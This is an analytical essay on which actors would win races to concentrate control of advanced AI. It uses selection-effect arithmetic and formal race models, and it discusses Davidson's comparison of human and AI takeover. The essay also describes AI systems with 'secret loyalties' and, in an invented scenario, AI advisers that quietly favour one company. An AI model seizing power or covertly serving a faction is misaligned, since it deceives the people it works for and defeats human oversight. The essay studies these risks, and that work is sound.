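# Which actors win races to concentrate control of advanced AI

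## What is the argument about who would win control of advanced AI?

Companies and governments are competing to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Whoever leads by a wide enough margin might gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Many writers on AI policy want power over the technology to stay spread out. Others argue that the future is more likely to go well if one well-intentioned group gains control and uses it wisely. A common objection to this second view is that the winners may be quite unlike the group its supporters had in mind.

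A *decisive advantage* is a lead in AI large enough to let its holder overrule all rivals if it chooses. *Concentrated control* means that one person or small group directs the most capable AI without effective checks. Either can exist without the other. A country could have a decisive advantage while its courts and legislature kept control of its AI programme, and a chief executive could direct the most capable AI unchecked while rivals were only weeks behind.

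### Why one developer might pull far ahead

AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and AI systems now do much of both. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, the company's AI, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. They also reported that, on a standing test of speeding up the code that trains a small AI, Claude's average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The research still depended on people, who chose which problems to work on and whose review of all the new code had become a bottleneck.

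If AI ever automates AI research, each generation could design a better successor, and an early lead might grow. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. The first developer to automate its research pulls ahead. Rivals then start the same loop, but they may never catch up if they begin far enough behind or if the leader's first jump is big enough. Expected timelines shortened in late 2026. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, relayed AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of very rapid progress very soon, and noted that there are many sceptics.

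Few organisations can afford to build a leading AI system. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the Oxford research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the computer chips for one already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

No one knows how large a lead would be decisive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares a nation facing another that is three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, but this is only an analogy. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the loop could also fizzle out. Progress could also come to depend less on very expensive training, which would let more firms catch up with the leaders. The argument about who would win depends only on a decisive advantage being a realistic possibility.

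A large organisation could lead in AI without a few people controlling it. Big projects have always needed many workers to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade them that the project is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that need, and 80,000 Hours expects that automation inside the leading organisations could leave very few people with a great deal of power.

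### Who the contenders are

A *contender* is any person, company, faction or state with a real chance of gaining concentrated control. AI developers are the obvious contenders. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, and *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that both companies were working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. After discussing authoritarian governments, Anthropic's Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

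Governments have armies and legal authority, which companies lack. Amodei ranks China second to the United States in AI and thinks it is the country most likely to take the lead. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy from the research institute RAND that aims to secure a geopolitical advantage for the United States on the way to superintelligence, and to keep humanity alive and in charge of its own affairs.

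Each of these bodies contains individuals and factions with interests of their own. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. One reason is that an AI workforce could be loyal to them personally. Another is that an AI system could have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated users. Helping a company therefore means helping whoever ends up directing it, including an insider who takes the project over.

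An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how the nesting might work. A company called Apex AI is the first to automate its research. The US government, fearing China, merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Those advisers quietly favour Apex, and within a few years executives from Apex and one other firm could openly take over the council if they needed to. Anyone who had supported the government project to keep AI under public authority would have helped these executives gain that power.

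A developer can compete for control of advanced AI without planning to rule anyone. Favaro and Clark point out that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead, which gives even a cautious developer a motive to keep going.

### Why someone might back one group

*Backing one group* means helping it gain control because its backers expect its values to produce a better future than shared power would. The *intended actor* is the well-intentioned group that these backers hope will win.

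Concentrating control of advanced AI has some practical attractions. 80,000 Hours regards concentrated power as one of the world's most pressing dangers, but acknowledges that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to skimp on safety, that a single dominant state would end the risk of great-power war, and that there would be fewer chances of misuse if fewer actors had dangerous capabilities. Amodei proposes a related but milder idea, a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. This favours one side in a contest, but members would keep their sovereignty, outsiders could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and Amodei wants checks on both governments and companies.

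The more ambitious motive comes from moral philosophy. Its fullest treatment is a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, partly with Fin Moorhouse, on how to make the long-term future go better. The series starts from the claim of "no easy eutopia", that only a narrow range of the futures we are likely to get captures most of the achievable value, unless people make a serious and coordinated effort to find the best ones. A civilisation could be rich and peaceful and still lose most of that value through one large mistake, for instance in how it treats digital minds.

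In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill uses a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of how well humanity does on several separate challenges, so failing one lowers the total value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four challenges, each either met or failed, and that many independent decision-makers give each an even chance of being met. The chance of meeting all four is about 6% (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Now suppose a single decision-maker handles all four, with a 40% chance that its judgement is sound on every challenge and a 60% chance that it is unsound on every one. It is less likely to meet any given challenge, but it has a 40% chance of meeting all four. In this model, a single ruler can do better than shared power without being better at any one challenge, because its successes come together. MacAskill then gives several reasons not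 to act on this argument, including doubt that people can tell who the responsible actors are.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) examines whether shared power would miss a narrow target. It considers two ways a society of many decision-makers might hit it. The first is that most people come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt will happen. People today agree about health, wealth and freedom because those things are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may disappear once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. Further reflection could also make people's views diverge, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close after ten metres, whatever their directions, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

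These points rest on a dilemma about whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, they will probably strike most people as strange, and people may avoid learning them or learn them without being motivated by them. If they don't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same moral views.

The other way is trade, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it the more promising. Imagine that most people want a pleasant and fairly conventional utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works less well when several groups want unlimited amounts of the same resources, and threats could poison it. It also fails if power is concentrated, since a small ruling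 group is less likely to contain anyone who holds the correct view. Taking all of this together, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at something like 5–10% of the best achievable, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

In section 5 of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly reject a pessimistic response to that figure, which is that if other people will not converge on the right values, the way to get a great future is to gather power for oneself. They distinguish three cases: hardly anyone's values converge, humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, and convergence is broad. They think the middle case is the least likely, and that people should act mainly on the assumption of broad convergence, because more is at stake there.

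Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the value of seeking power with the value of improving humanity's chance of survival. Without convergence, suppose a person holds a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if that person held all of it. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply the person's power by a hundred, which would raise the future's value to a millionth of the maximum, a gain of about one part in a million. With broad convergence, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of what is possible. Raising the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points also adds one part in a million (0.00001 × 0.10). Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes their life to improving humanity's chance of survival can raise it by more than that, without seeking power.

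The comparison has an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, which includes the people who matter most here. For the head of a leading AI company, or a donor who could tip the contest, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of full control would be worth ten thousand times the gain in the example. Backing a like-minded group also requires the group's values to stay close to the backer's own as both reflect, a condition that doesn't apply to seeking power for oneself. This is a version of the middle case, with "followers of the same moral worldview" in place of "humans". If nobody's values converge, even a friendly group's values will drift from the backer's, and if nearly everybody's do, it matters less which group is in charge.

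### The objection

Suppose that the pessimist is right about shared power, and that some group does have values good enough to do better. The objection is that helping such a group is a different act from putting it in charge:

1. Control of advanced AI goes to whoever wins a contest for it.
2. Ruthlessness, secrecy and risk tolerance raise a contender's chance of winning.
3. Those traits go with worse values, or with worse use of power.
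4. So the expected winner is worse than the intended actor.
5. So the case for backing one group must be judged by the expected winner, and not by the intended actor.

*Ruthlessness* here means willingness to deceive, harm or break rules in order to win, and *risk tolerance* means willingness to accept a higher chance of disaster in exchange for a higher chance of winning. Neither is the same as having bad long-term aims. A person might lie to win and then govern generously, so premise 3 is needed as a separate claim. The "expected winner" in premise 4 is an average over all possible winners, weighted by their chances of winning. The conclusion does not settle whether backing one group is a mistake. That depends on how much worse than the intended actor the winner can be before shared power becomes the better option.

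Davidson comes closest to stating the objection directly, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He asks whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to seize the world, and insists that the human in this comparison should be the typical person who would actually seize power, who is probably less moral than the average person.

### Three ways the winner can differ from the intended actor

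80,000 Hours suggests that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. This argument relies on *self-selection*, the difference between people who enter a contest and those who could enter but decline. For example, when a block of flats needs someone to chair its residents' committee, most of the people who would do the job well don't stand. Even before anyone votes, the candidates are people who like being in charge or have a quarrel with a neighbour.

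A *selection effect* is the difference between the typical contender and the typical winner that arises because some traits help contenders win. Suppose twenty people apply for a job and a few exaggerate their experience. If the interviewer cannot check, the exaggerators are more likely to get the offer, so the person hired will on average be less honest than the applicants, although no applicant has changed. Premise 2 describes only this mechanism. Self-selection could make premise 4 true even if ruthlessness gave no advantage once the contest had begun.

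*Adaptation* is a change in a contender's conduct or values caused by competing. For example, a restaurant owner who despises fake reviews might start buying them after watching two rivals do so and losing customers for a year. Even if backers choose well and their candidate wins, adaptation leaves them with a different group from the one they chose. Careful vetting beforehand gives little protection because the trait that matters did not exist yet.

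## How far can the winner's values differ from those of a typical contender?

Depending on what we assume about self-selection and selection effects, the winner could have much the same values as the average contender or be almost certain to be ruthless. The two examples below illustrate this using simple arithmetic and made-up numbers.

### Ten contenders, two of them ruthless

Suppose ten contenders could compete for control of advanced AI and two of them are ruthless. If all ten have the same chance of winning, the winner will be ruthless 20% of the time.

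Now suppose that each of the two ruthless contenders is three times as likely to win as each of the other eight. This is like a lottery in which each ruthless contender holds three tickets and each of the others holds one. The ruthless contenders hold 6 of the 14 tickets, so one of them wins about 43% of the time, and the winner is still more likely to be one of the other eight.

Finally, suppose that each ruthless contender tries for control with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. On average, the ruthless contenders together now bring 5.4 tickets to the draw (2 × 0.9 × 3) and the others bring 0.8 (8 × 0.1 × 1), so a ruthless contender wins about 87% of the time (5.4 ÷ 6.2). This is an approximation based on averages, but going through every possible line-up gives almost the same answer, 88%.

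Self-selection contributes more to this result than the advantage in the contest does. If ruthless contenders were more eager to try but no better at winning, they would have 1.8 tickets against the others' 0.8 and still win 69% of the time.

The same calculation is easier to adapt when written as odds. Before any selection, the odds that the winner is ruthless are 2 to 8. Ruthless contenders are nine times as likely to try and three times as likely to win if they do, which multiplies the odds by 27 to give 54 to 8, a probability of 87%. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one potential contender in a hundred were ruthless, multiplying the odds by 27 would give only about a 21% chance that the winner is ruthless.

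How much is lost when a ruthless contender wins depends on premise 3, the claim that ruthlessness goes with worse values or worse use of power. Suppose the future is worth 60 points under an ordinary winner and 50 under a ruthless one. Raising the chance of a ruthless winner from 20% to 87% lowers the expected value of the future from 58 points to about 51. If the future under a ruthless winner is worth only 10 points, the same change lowers the expected value from 50 points to about 16.

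### When values vary by degree

Real contenders don't fall neatly into two types, so a second example gives each contender one score for how good its values are and another for how well it competes. The best competitor wins. Both scores follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations, with about two-thirds of contenders within one standard deviation of the average on each score. The correlation between the two scores is −*r*, so a contender's values are unrelated to its chances of winning when *r* is 0, and the contender with the worst values always wins when *r* is 1.

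If the strongest of ten contenders wins and competitive strength follows a bell curve, the winner will on average be 1.54 standard deviations stronger than the mean, according to a table from the University of Washington. For each standard deviation by which a contender's strength is above average, its values are on average *r* standard deviations below average. The winner's expected values are therefore 1.54 × *r* standard deviations below average, which is 0.46 if *r* is 0.3 and 0.08 if *r* is 0.05.

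This is a special case of a statistical result about pairs of related measurements. Pham (2020) uses the result to speed up searches through large datasets in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. The table below applies it to races with different numbers of contenders.

| Number of contenders | Winner's average competitive strength | Winner's average values if *r* = 0.05 | Winner's average values if *r* = 0.3 |
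|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +0.85 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| 5 | +1.16 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| 10 | +1.54 | −0.08 | −0.46 |
| 100 | +2.51 | −0.13 | −0.75 |

The correlation matters more than the number of contenders. Raising *r* from 0.05 to 0.3 makes the shortfall six times as large. Adding contenders has a much weaker effect, because the best of a large group is only a little better than the best of a medium-sized one. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the average distance between the highest and lowest of ten draws at 3.08 standard deviations, and of a hundred draws at 5.02. The expected maximum is half that distance above the mean, so going from ten contenders to a hundred increases the shortfall by less than two-thirds.

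Although winners' values fall short by 0.46 on average, some winners have good values. Pham's formulas imply that, with ten contenders and *r* at 0.3, the winner has better values than the average contender about one time in three, because winners' values are almost as spread out as those of contenders in general. The contender with the worst values also usually loses. Gwern simulated how often the same member of a group comes top on two related traits in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With ten members and a correlation of 0.25, it happened about 18% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If values and success had a correlation of −0.25, the contender with the worst values would also win about 18% of the time.

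A modest change in the average can have a large effect on the extremes. About 2.3% of contenders have values more than two standard deviations below average. With ten contenders and *r* at 0.3, almost 6% of winners do. This matters if most of the harm would come from a few exceptionally bad rulers.

A realistic value for *r* depends on both premises 2 and 3. Suppose ruthlessness is the only link between values and success, and has a correlation of 0.3 with success and −0.5 with good values. Multiplying the sizes of these correlations gives an *r* of 0.15, so the winner among ten contenders would be expected to have values 0.23 standard deviations below average. Both correlations have to be fairly strong for selection to make the winner's values much worse than average. Good values might also help a contender directly, such as by attracting staff and allies who trust it. That would lower *r*,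 and could even make the winner's values better than the average contender's.

Premise 4 compares the expected winner with the intended actor, which presumably has better values than most contenders. Suppose the intended actor's values are one standard deviation better than average, and its chance of winning is no better than an average contender's. If *r* is 0.3, the expected winner's values are about 1.46 standard deviations worse than the intended actor's. If *r* were zero, the gap would still be one standard deviation, because someone else would probably win. Premise 4 can therefore be true even if premises 2 and 3 are false.

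### Judging by who would actually seize power

Davidson reasons similarly in his note for Forethought on human and AI takeover. He expects future AI systems to have better values, on average, than a randomly chosen person, but he compares only the people and AIs that would seize power.

He illustrates this with a graph that runs from "evil" to "saint". A narrow curve shows how human values vary, and a much wider one shows the possible values of future AI systems, which people know far less about. A line marks how bad an actor's values would have to be for it to seize power. The AI curve has the better average, but because it is so wide, more of it lies far beyond the line. An AI that seized power could therefore be worse than a human who did.

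When only those at one extreme seize power, the spread of values can matter more than the average. Suppose, on a hypothetical scale where higher is better, human values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and anyone below −2 seizes power. The humans who seize power then average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though the average AI has better values than the average human. If the standard deviation for humans were 2 instead, the humans who seize power would average about −3.

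As Davidson himself points out, the graph overstates the strength of selection by treating bad enough values as sufficient for seizing power. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how far they feel bound to cooperate and to respect property, law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. "All consequentialists want to take over!" he writes, meaning that anyone who judges actions purely by their results has a reason to seize power, whatever results they want. Someone with generous aims but no scruples about the law might therefore be more likely to seize power than a selfish person who respects the law.

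A seizure of power is strong evidence of ruthlessness but much weaker evidence of bad aims. Suppose that only people more than two standard deviations below average in respect for rules would seize power. As a group, they are about 2.4 standard deviations below average on that trait. If respect for rules has a correlation of 0.3 with having good long-term aims, then by the formula from the previous example, their aims are only about 0.7 standard deviations below average. If the correlation is 0.1, their aims are about 0.2 standard deviations below average.

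Davidson draws this conclusion only for AI. Training could fail to make an AI accept human control and still give it fairly good values, so he treats an AI takeover as only moderate evidence that the AI's values are bad. He is less reassuring about people. He thinks a person who seizes power could well be self-obsessed, with the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and that selection could be very strong, though a secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat anyone. These views are compatible if disrespect for rules and cruelty are more closely linked in people than in AI systems.

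Davidson also softened one claim between versions. In January 2025, the summary described people willing to take over as "likely dark triad", but by May it described them as "more likely to have dark triad traits". This difference matters when a trait is rare. If 5% of contenders have a trait and it triples their odds of winning, only about 14% of winners have it.

His argument applies most directly to someone who seizes power illegally. A company that out-competes its rivals, or an official whom a government puts in charge of a national project, might gain concentrated control without breaking the law. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of how much they respect rules.

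### How readers responded

Davidson's Forethought note also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. One commenter thought the note's arguments supported the opposite conclusion from its title, that human takeover would be the better outcome on average, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Several objections imply that selection among humans can do only limited harm, because even a winner far worse than the typical contender would leave a good deal of value intact. One commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that took over would have unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. Another pointed out that a human ruler can die or have a change of heart, so the world could recover more easily. A third thought that dictators rarely care what happens in distant galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out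 well even if the region around the dictator didn't.

Others disagreed with each of these points. Past conquerors had to treat some people well because they needed their cooperation, but a ruler with advanced AI might not need anyone. Such a ruler could use AI to become immortal and make their position permanent. Many people have strong views about how everyone else should live, and a ruler who wanted as many resources as possible would have no reason to leave distant galaxies alone. One commenter on the Forethought note expected people who try to take over the world to be more like brutal dictators than like the median person. There is no direct evidence for any of these arguments, since nobody has ever held that much power.

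Two replies address which group to average over. According to the first, someone deciding whether to work on AI alignment should compare the cases where alignment barely succeeds with those where it barely fails, because those are the cases that extra work could change. Similarly, a donor deciding whether to back one group should want to know who would win in the cases where the donation changes the outcome, and that winner may differ from the average one.

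The second reply concerns how someone gains control. Suppose AI companies hold back from using their systems to speed up AI research, but fail to protect the files that contain them. Control then goes to people able and willing to break into a large corporation or the US government. The commenter expects them to be worse than whoever would be in charge if security were good. In terms of the first example, poor security adds ruthless contenders and gives them more tickets. Who wins therefore depends partly on rules and defences that people can change.

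### When selection is weak

If contenders have similar values, the winner's values can't differ much from a typical contender's. The table gives shortfalls in units of the spread among contenders, so if contenders' values vary a third as much as those of people in general, a shortfall of 0.46 is only about 0.15 on the scale of the whole population. One of the LessWrong commenters gave an extreme case. Someone who already expects almost every highly capable AI to have bad goals would learn very little about an AI's goals from its takeover.

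Contenders with similar values do not necessarily have good ones. They may be alike because self-selection has already removed everyone else. *What is malevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that malevolent traits are common enough that there would be a real risk even if the people in control of transformative AI were no more malevolent than the general population. The essay also predicts that people in power will be substantially more likely than others to behave malevolently, a claim that needs evidence about personality and careers.

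Selection for ruthlessness is also weak when success depends mostly on other things, such as money, talent or luck. The correlation between ruthlessness and success is the square root of the share of variation in success that ruthlessness accounts for, so it is 0.3 if that share is 9% and 0.1 if it is 1%. If ruthlessness has a correlation of −0.5 with good values, as assumed earlier, a share of 1% makes *r* only 0.05, and the expected winner of ten contenders has almost the same values as the average contender.

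This protection can disappear near the front of a race. Suppose that ruthlessness accounts for 9% of the variation in success across a broad group of AI developers. The few leaders may all have plenty of money and excellent researchers. If everything except ruthlessness contributes only a tenth as much variation among them, ruthlessness accounts for about half of the variation in their success. Its correlation with success rises from 0.3 to about 0.7, which makes *r* about 0.35. Similarly, professional basketball players vary so little in height that other qualities explain more of the differences in their performance. A contest between well-matched rivals may therefore select more strongly for ruthlessness than one in which a single rival has far more money or computing power than the rest.

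A small field weakens selection too. According to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, only a few organisations develop frontier AI, and a small number of people lead them. With three contenders and *r* at 0.3, the winner's values are expected to be only a quarter of a standard deviation below average. Chance matters more, because the average values of three randomly chosen contenders typically differ from the wider average by about 0.58 standard deviations in either direction. Backers can therefore learn more from studying each contender than from a general rule about what kind of contender wins.

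But the leaders of those organisations may have won earlier contests against many more people. Suppose each of three chief executives reached the top by beating 99 colleagues, and that *r* was also 0.3 in those contests. Before the three competed with each other, their values would already be, on average, 0.75 standard deviations worse than those of the colleagues they started out with.

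## Do formal models show that the less careful developer wins?

According to premise 2, ruthlessness, secrecy and risk tolerance raise a contender's chance of winning. Researchers have explored part of this idea with mathematical models of AI races, in which developers can move faster by taking less care. Most of these models assume that all developers are alike, so they can explain why a race is dangerous but can't show that one kind of developer tends to win. In models where developers differ, the less careful one often has an advantage. The size of this advantage depends on how much faster a developer can move by being careless and on whether the careless developer avoids causing a disaster.

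### A race between identical teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

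The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. That gain is small if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but enough to overtake any fully careful rival if they range from 0 to 0.5.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

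Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so it is ε/*n*. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own safety level, the gain equals the cost:

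*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, every team sets its safety at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. With only two teams, even complete enemies would take full precautions. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a team's lack of precautions does harm only if that team wins.

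*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team the same payoff of zero after a disaster, so these results don't depend on any team expecting to escape the consequences.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams are more careful than weak ones. A team with capability *x* sets its safety at *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With five teams and an enmity of 1, its safety is a fifth of its capability.

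If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at *s*. The runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can set without giving the runner-up a reason to cut safety and win. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3 when enmity is 1, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5.

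The formulas give these chances of disaster for five teams with an enmity of 1:

| µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Knowing less about capabilities never makes the race more dangerous in this model. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which is much more common.

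The teams in this model have the same enmity and the same view of disaster, and differ only in capability. In all three cases, the most capable team wins. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety, so precautions don't affect the order in which they finish. When each team knows its own capability, the winner is also the most careful team. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, safety averages 0.2 across all teams and 0.33 among winners. The model supports the claim that competition makes every team less safe, but not the claim that the worst team wins.

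### When one team takes less care

Character can affect who wins if the model is changed slightly so that each team has fixed habits and doesn't adjust to the other. In an example that does not come from Armstrong and colleagues, the careful team always sets its safety at 0.9 and the less careful team at 0.4, which gives the less careful team a head start of 0.5. The careful team wins only if its capability is more than 0.5 higher than its rival's, which has a probability of (µ − 0.5)²/(2µ²) if µ is at least 0.5.

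| µ | Less careful team wins | Race ends in disaster | Less careful team's share of races without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 54% | 76% |
| 2 | 72% | 46% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 55% | 37% | 35% |

The less careful team is always more likely to finish first, but its advantage shrinks as µ, the importance of capability, increases. It wins seven out of eight races at µ = 1 and about three out of five at µ = 5.

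The team that finishes first gains control only if its AI doesn't cause a disaster. When µ is 1, the less careful team finishes first and avoids a disaster in 35% of all races (0.875 × 0.4), and the careful team does so in about 11% (0.125 × 0.9). The less careful team therefore gains control in 76% of the races that end without a disaster. When µ is above about 2.3, the careful team gains control in most of these races, even though the less careful team still finishes first more often overall.

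Disasters filter out only teams whose carelessness could cause one. Suppose the second team is as careful as the first but gains its head start of 0.5 by stealing research or deceiving regulators. Both teams' systems are equally safe, so at µ = 1 the ruthless team holds control in 87.5% of the races that end without a disaster. Ruthlessness can therefore be a more reliable way to gain control than risk tolerance.

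The filter also depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If each team in the example could cause a disaster whether or not it won, the world's chance of surviving would be the same whoever finished first. Survival would then give no evidence about who had won, and the less careful team's share would return to 87.5%.

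Real teams would probably adjust to each other. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that teams in their model could have different levels of enmity, and this is easy to work out for two teams that don't know anyone's capability. Suppose µ is 1, and one team has an enmity of 0.2 and the other an enmity of 1. In equilibrium, the moderate team takes full precautions and the hostile team sets its safety at about 0.82. The hostile team wins two-thirds of all races, and 62% of those that end without a disaster. If both teams were hostile, each would set its safety at only 0.5. A careful rival makes the hostile team more careful, because the hostile team wins more often and so has more to lose from taking risks. It still has an advantage, but a smaller one than in the example with fixed habits.

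### How much caution costs

The effect of caution on a developer's chance of winning depends on how valuable a head start is. Gan, an economist, models three identical labs during a period of rapid AI progress, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the main scenario, each month of lead over a rival raises a lab's odds of beating that rival by about 8%, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

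Gan uses the model to study risk, but its formulas also show what happens to a lab that holds back alone. Racing labs use half their computing power for this research. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, its rivals reduce theirs only to 46%. The cautious lab then finishes about ten months after them, and its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 19%. If it slows to the pace that would be best for all three labs together, its chance falls to about 1%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

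A rule that made all three labs adopt that slower pace would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6% and leave each lab with a one-in-three chance of winning. In this model, caution lowers a lab's chance of winning only if the lab is more cautious than its rivals.

These figures depend on an assumed value for a head start. Gan chose the value that would lead labs to spend half of their computing power on research despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, a much smaller value explains the same behaviour. A year's lead then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and a lab that cut its research share to 10% while its rivals stayed at 50% would still win about 31% of the time. Caution could therefore lower a lab's chance of winning by a lot or hardly at all, depending on the value of a head start, which nobody has measured.

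### When boldness helps a contender win

Contenders also take risks with their own money and position. Economists have studied this in contests where people spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. A cautious person has a reason to spend less, because what they spend may be wasted, and a reason to spend more, because spending makes defeat less likely.

Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that the more cautious contestant always has the better chance of winning when limited liability caps the loser's losses. If the loser ends up with the same amount however much it spent, extra effort reduces only the winner's payoff, so a cautious contestant is more willing to give up some of its potential winnings to reduce its risk of losing. Without limited liability, there is no general answer.

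In the contests that *The Contest Winner* (2010) analyses, a less skilled but bolder contestant can be more likely to win than a more skilled but more cautious one. This happens when the difference in caution is proportionally larger than the difference in skill and the prize is valuable enough. For example, a contestant whose rival is twice as skilled but three times as averse to risk would be the favourite if the prize were large enough. Control of advanced AI would be an enormous prize, so this result gives some support to premise 2. However, the result depends on a particular mathematical model of attitudes to risk, and it concerns risks to the contestant alone.

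A contender may also gamble because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, and in each period the state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

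A state that is behind but still capable is the most tempted to gamble on cruder technology. It does so if it strongly dislikes the prospect of its rival winning and the technology has a good chance of working. A state that is far behind usually gives up, and two evenly matched states may both be cautious because each can hope to win safely.

An example with invented numbers shows how much gambling can help the trailing state. Suppose each of its attempts succeeds 39% of the time, causes a disaster 11% of the time and otherwise has no effect. The leader understands the technology better, so each of its attempts succeeds 49% of the time and causes a disaster only 1% of the time. If each state is equally likely to go first and they take turns until the race ends, the leader wins 49% of races, the trailing state wins 39%, and 12% end in disaster, so gambling gives the trailing state fairly close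 to an even chance.

The model therefore addresses who wins as well as how much risk the contenders take. But the two states have identical preferences, and they would swap behaviour if they swapped places. A reckless winner in this model may have been reckless only because it was behind, and a well-intentioned group that felt as strongly about its rival would be tempted to take the same risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human players, found that falling behind led to unsafe development.

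Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, the states may act cautiously if using the most powerful version would cause a disaster more than about 20% of the time. Below about 17%, both states always use the most powerful version they have. This affects how much risk the states take, but is no reason to expect a different kind of winner.

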